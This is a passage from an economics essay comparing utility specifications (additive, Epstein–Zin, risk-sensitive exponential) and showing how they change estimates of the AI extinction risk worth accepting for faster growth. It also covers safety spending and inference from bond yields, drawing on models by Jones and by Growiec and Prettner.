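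The conversion assumes additive utility with constant relative risk aversion, and it uses a coefficient of 2 for the growth figure. We can redo the extinction part using the effective discount factor above, with γ = 0.5 and extinction valued at zero. At ψ = 1.5, the same fall in yields would imply that the yearly probability of extinction fell by about 0.15 percentage points rather than 0.098. At ψ = 0.5, it would imply that the probability rose by about 0.05 percentage points. Even if we set the last case aside, an estimate of extinction risk from bond yields depends heavily on the utility function.

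Andrews and Farboodi also have a test that does not depend on this conversion. Ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds are equally worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction alone should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio rose around the releases for bonds with maturities of nine years or more. Something other than the chance of an extreme outcome must therefore have changed. For example, expected inflation may have fallen.

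The fall in yields has several other possible explanations. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches owners of risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds gain little or lose their wages. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy households richer, and because they save much of what they gain, their demand for safe assets pushes rates down. Howard Kung and co-authors suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this idea, because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

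The risk of a catastrophe that people survive could lower interest rates, because a bond that still pays out when everyone is poor is worth having. Nobody can collect on a bond after extinction, so investors who became more worried about AI could push yields down or up depending on which kind of disaster they had in mind.

None of these explanations clearly accounts for the difference between good and bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose slightly on average even around those 13 releases. Their evidence that AI news moves the bond market is fairly good, but we can seemingly learn very little from it about how likely investors think extinction is.

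### Repairing the formula

Hugonnier and colleagues allow a different risk-aversion coefficient for each kind of risk. γ can be high for financial losses while the coefficient for death stays below 1, and they report that survey data on American households are consistent with this. The drawback is that the amount people would give up to avoid a loss jumps between near-total loss and extinction. With a coefficient of 2 for losses that people survive and 0.5 for extinction, people would give up 91% of their consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing 99.9% of it, but only 2% to avoid a 1% chance of extinction. Few people would say that humanity surviving in desperate poverty is so much worse than extinction.

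One could instead keep γ above 1 and value death at some low but positive level of consumption. The average then no longer contains a zero, and the first table above gives the results. At γ = 2, if being dead is as good as living on 10% of present consumption, a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 8.3% of consumption. If the level is 1%, the same risk is as bad as losing 50%. The result therefore depends mainly on this level, which is very hard to know. The approach also implies that anyone who expects a life worth less than that level would rather be dead. If the level stays fixed while consumption grows tenfold, the loss rises from 8.3% to 50%.

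Economists can choose such a level from how much money people give up for small reductions in their own risk of death, for example when they buy a safer car or turn down a better-paid but more dangerous job. The version with γ below 1 and death at zero is hard to fit to this evidence because it has no free number to adjust. By our calculation, when consumption is steady and the risk is small, a year of life is worth 1/(1−γ) times a year's consumption. At γ = 0.5, that is two years' consumption. If the evidence points to five, γ has to be 0.8, whatever people think about other gambles. The same coefficient then sets both the value of life and the aversion to risk, although Epstein–Zin utility was meant to avoid giving one coefficient two roles.

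Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, argue that Epstein–Zin preferences add flexibility that economists need to explain the evidence on the value of life, and that these preferences work even when ψ is low. Bommier and colleagues object that with ψ below 1 the model produces absurd saving plans, in which people consume almost nothing when young and enormous amounts in old age. Cordoba and Ripoll correct for this with a term for health that declines with age, but the correction works only if better health makes people worse off.

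Bommier and colleagues prefer the exponential form, the risk-sensitive preferences of Hansen and Sargent. Set the utility of death at zero, and let U′ be the utility of the future if people survive. With an extinction risk of π, the formula becomes

U = (1−β)·u(c) − (β/k)·log[(1−π)·e^(−kU′) + π].

Nothing in this formula becomes infinite, however large k is. For example, in units where U′ is 1 if people survive and 0 if they go extinct, a 1% chance of extinction lowers the certainty equivalent by 1% when k is zero, by 1.7% at k = 1, by 18% at k = 5 and by 54% at k = 10. When k is zero, utility is additive and people have no aversion to risk about how long they live. Leaving discounting aside, they are indifferent between 40 more years for certain and a coin toss between 20 and 60. When k is above zero, they prefer the certain 40 years and are also more averse to extinction.

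The exponential form restores the link between extinction and interest rates as well. We find that the effective discount factor is

β·(1−π) / (1−π + π·e^(kU′)).

As long as survival is better than extinction, U′ is positive and the risk always raises the interest rate, by more than in the additive model if k is above zero. When kU′ is 1, a risk of 1% a year adds about 2.7 percentage points to the rate. This agrees with what Bommier and colleagues prove for individuals in a two-period model. If people value their lives, those who are more risk-averse save less and spend more now, so that they lose less if they die early. The result reverses if the model makes death better than life. The common practice of leaving the dead state out of the average therefore distorts conclusions about saving, even when nobody in the model can affect the risk of death.

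The exponential form also has drawbacks. The modeller must choose both k and a constant in u that sets the value of life, and if ψ is below 1 and constant, a life of extreme poverty is still worse than death. Aversion to extinction also depends on how good life is, because k multiplies U′. As people grow richer they become more cautious, without limit if ψ is 1 or more and up to a ceiling if it is below 1. That may well be right, since they have more to lose, but it makes the answer depend heavily on the shape of u. But with this form, Bommier and colleagues can match how much households save and invest in shares, and explain why so few buy annuities, using a value of life taken from the evidence. On balance it seems the best of these repairs, since it neither makes extinction infinitely bad nor leads people to save more because they may not survive.

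All of this evidence concerns the deaths of individuals, who usually leave other people behind. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains that having children partly insures people who care about them against their own death, because the children will go on consuming. Extinction removes that insurance, so a value of life taken from wages or car prices may be too low for extinction. Like a γ taken from share prices, it also leaves out people not yet born.

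## What separating risk from time would change in models of AI growth and extinction

The best-known model of AI growth and extinction is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), where the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction society should accept in return for much faster growth. The model uses additive expected utility rather than Epstein–Zin utility, with a single coefficient, η (which Jones writes as γ). Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count the revised version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), among the models with standard utility too.

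### How Jones sets the limit

In the 2023 version, a year of life with consumption c gives utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η),

and death gives zero. Jones chooses the constant ū to fit what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. That evidence puts the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of perhaps 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. With present consumption set to 1, u(1) must be 6, which makes ū equal to 7 at η = 2.

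Jones starts with a simple case in which society chooses how many years to run an AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1% chance of losing it then cancels the 10% gain. With log utility (η = 1), that point comes after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated risk is 33%. At η = 2, it comes after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should never start, because a year of life is already worth six years' consumption and a 2% chance of losing it outweighs the 10% gain.

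The simple case assumes no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 when utility is nearly logarithmic.

Jones's second model has ordinary growth too, and a single decision. If society deploys AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ; otherwise consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. Write U0 for lifetime utility without AI and Uai for lifetime utility with AI if humanity survives. Deployment is worthwhile when (1−δ)·Uai is greater than U0, so the extinction cutoff is

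δ* = 1 − U0/Uai.

With growth at a steady rate g, lifetime utility per person alive today is

U = ū/r − 1/[(η−1)·(r + (η−1)g)],

where r is the rate of impatience plus the death rate minus the birth rate, or 2% in Jones's baseline. At η = 2, U0 is 350 − 25 = 325 and Uai is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. AI makes the future about 5% better, which justifies a risk of 4.9%. Jones reports these cutoffs:

| η | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the mortality |
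|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The singularity here means infinite consumption, starting immediately. It adds little at η = 2 because a year's utility can never exceed 7 and is already 6. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity." At η = 1.01, the limit is 106, so the singularity can add much more.

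This ceiling does not limit the gains from longer lives. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, and this alone justifies a 25% risk. Part of the gain comes from extra people, because the population grows faster when the birth rate stays the same. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that r is almost zero with AI, a singularity that also halves mortality justifies a 91% risk even at η = 3. Without the fall in mortality, the same change in discounting lowers the cutoff to 0.9%.

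The 91% figure depends on how the model discounts future people. Houlden describes a later version in which society can discount future generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own lives. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarizes the published article and gives a cutoff of 33% for log utility, 2% or less for η of 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI halves mortality, even when society doesn't discount future generations.

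### Aversion to the gamble itself

The only risk in this model is whether humanity survives, since growth after survival is certain. The planner multiplies Uai by its probability, with no further penalty for risk, so η, which Jones calls risk aversion, matters only through how fast extra consumption loses value. An η of 2 corresponds to a ψ of 0.5, the average estimate in studies of saving. Jones's low cutoffs therefore depend on the claim that people who are already rich gain little from becoming much richer. Someone could accept that claim and still disagree about how much risk to take.

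We can separate these two attitudes by adding a coefficient α (alpha) for aversion to gambles over lifetime utility. Suppose the planner ranks gambles by the expected value of U^(1−α), with α below 1. Extinction still contributes zero, so AI is worth deploying when (1−δ)·Uai^(1−α) is greater than U0^(1−α). The cutoff becomes

δ* = 1 − (1 − Jones's cutoff)^(1−α).

At α = 0 this is Jones's own result. At α = 0.5 an even chance of extinction is as bad as losing three quarters of lifetime utility for certain, and we get these cutoffs:

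| η | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 19% | 74% | 35% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 14% |

Small cutoffs shrink roughly in proportion to 1−α, so at α = 0.9 the 4.9% cutoff falls to 0.5%. As α approaches 1, all the cutoffs go to zero. Two drawbacks of Epstein–Zin utility do not arise here. All the risk is resolved at deployment, so a preference for resolving uncertainty early has no effect, and there is no certain consumption before the draw that could lead to a dominated choice.

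But these figures assume that ū stays fixed, which is doubtful. If people have an α of 0.5 towards their own deaths, they pay about twice as much to avoid small risks of dying as the expected loss of utility would justify. The same payments then imply that a year of life gives only about half as much utility. With ū adjusted, the cutoffs at 10% growth are 28%, 4.4% and 1.8%, not far from Jones's 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%.

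Most of the effect disappears when η is 2 or 3. The value of life measures how people trade money against a risk of death, so it already includes their aversion to that risk. α makes a large difference only if society should be more averse to extinction than people are to their own deaths.

### Borrowing coefficients from finance

Using Epstein–Zin utility in Jones's model with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, values taken from asset pricing, would give a useless result rather than the moderately more cautious answer an economist might expect. When ψ is above 1, 1/ψ is below 1, and utility from consumption has no upper bound. A singularity then gives infinite lifetime utility, so for any α below 1 it justifies every risk short of certain extinction. Jones gets the same result for η of 1 or less and calls it "unappealing".

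Lifetime utility can become infinite even without a singularity. At ψ = 1.5 and with Jones's r of 2%, permanent growth of 6% a year is enough. Growiec and Prettner get the same result with η = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3%, where growth of 10% a year justifies any risk short of certainty.

The finance value of γ produces the opposite extreme. If death has a value of zero, the usual Epstein–Zin formula amounts to setting

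1−α = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ),

which is the exponent Θ in the climate model DSICE. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, α is 28, and the usual formula's infinite aversion to extinction returns, so society should refuse AI at any risk above zero. With γ just below 1, it should accept any risk below 100%. A model that jumps from one answer to the other as γ passes 1 cannot help anyone to choose.

The exponential form avoids both extremes because it limits how much a better future can count in the gamble, even if utility from consumption is unbounded. In units where lifetime utility without AI is 1, the cutoff is e^(−k) even if AI makes lifetime utility infinite. The cutoff depends heavily on k, falling from 37% at k = 1 to 0.7% at k = 5 and 0.005% at k = 10.

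Houlden reports an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that also gives a reason to doubt Jones's low cutoffs. They are low because of a ceiling, ū, on the utility from consumption, and Trammell argues that new products raise this ceiling over time. A thousand years ago, no amount of wealth could buy antibiotics. If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, ū should rise, and a planner at η = 2 should accept more risk than 4.9%. This seems a serious objection to treating the low cutoffs as settled, because the estimates of η come from people choosing among goods that already exist.

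### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend to make AI safer. Utility is again additive with a constant, and η is 2. Jones starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

If s is the share of output that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

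s/(1−s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life).

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of just 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

In Jones's baseline, society faces a 1% risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output in each of the ten years, even though the calculation places no value on future generations. Jones also drew the uncertain numbers at random ten million times. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation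 raises the average to 18.4%. Allowing risks of up to 10% instead of 2% raises it to 20.7%.

Separating risk from time would change these results less than one might expect. With an α of 0.5 and utility unchanged, a small extinction risk counts about twice as much, and Jones finds that doubling the risk raises spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of output. But the $10 million value of life already reflects people's aversion to dying, so if α describes that same aversion, spending stays at about 15.8%. By our calculation from Jones's formulas, raising ψ from 0.5 to 1.5 while keeping the value of life fixed raises spending only to about 19%, because people then mind a temporary cut in consumption less. The value of ψ used in finance causes no problem here because the model takes the value of the future from evidence instead of adding up the benefits of endless growth.

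### A much stricter cutoff

Growiec and Prettner get far lower cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk than Jones. In their baseline, η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI that takes over from human decision-makers raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, society should accept the takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The cutoff is 45% with η = 1 and about 0.001% with η = 2. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, society should accept the takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later.

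Most of this caution comes from the high value of life in Growiec and Prettner's model, although they attribute it to risk aversion. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and treat death as equally bad. Their cutoffs at η = 1, 1.5 and 2 each imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At η = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Raising the subsistence level alone until a year of life is worth six years' consumption increases the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Adding an α of 0.5 to their original model only halves the cutoff, from 0.28% to 0.14%.

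Their estimates of what society should pay for safety are more robust because they use log utility, which implies that a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption. People would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption instead, they would give up about 80%.

Growiec and Prettner use a utility function that ties willingness to risk extinction to willingness to shift consumption over time. They warn that the two may be largely unrelated, and they leave Epstein–Zin utility to future work.

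We found no published model of AI growth and extinction that uses recursive preferences. The nearest work is *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), which opens with experts who disagree about whether AI will cause extinction, but its subject is how a planner should combine conflicting beliefs when any of them may be wrong. One special case is Hansen and Sargent's criterion, which has the same exponential form as their risk-sensitive preferences, except that k now measures distrust of the stated probabilities. A planner with k = 1, in the units used above, treats a 1% chance of extinction as if it were 2.7%, and one with k = 5 treats it as 60%. Such distrust may be a better reason for a positive k than a dislike of risk, since nobody knows the probability of extinction from AI.

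Mudekereza also finds that a utilitarian planner worried about mistaken beliefs may adopt one person's belief rather than average them. Estimates of extinction risk from AI range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so whose belief the planner adopts would matter more than any coefficient in these models.

### One death in ten, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

At the end of the working paper, Jones points out that the model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones notes that this could justify lower cutoffs.

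Replacing additive utility with Epstein–Zin utility is not enough to capture this feeling. The usual formula is based on the consumption of one representative person. If a tenth of the population dies and the survivors consume as much as before, that person's consumption is unchanged and the formula shows no loss. The modeller can include the representative person's chance of dying, but that chance is 10% in both cases, so the formula ranks them equally however high γ is.

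To distinguish a 10% chance of extinction from the certain death of a tenth of humanity, the planner has to add up lifetime utility across people and apply α to the total. The certain deaths leave 90% of total lifetime utility. At α = 0.5, the 10% chance of extinction is as bad as keeping 81% for certain, or losing 19% of humanity.

The same planner would therefore let 11% of people die for certain rather than accept a 10% chance of extinction, although each person would be more likely to survive under the gamble. If people care only about their own survival, the planner is overriding a preference they all share. The natural reply is that people also care about other things, including whether their children outlive them. Growiec and Prettner also cite work by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution should make us more averse to risks that strike everyone together than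 to equal risks that strike people separately.

Risk aversion may not explain all of the feeling that extinction is worse, because a population can recover from losing a tenth of its members but not from extinction. In Jones's model the population grows at a fixed rate whatever its size, so a loss of 10% today means 10% fewer people in every later generation. If the survivors could replace the people lost, extinction would be worse even at α = 0.
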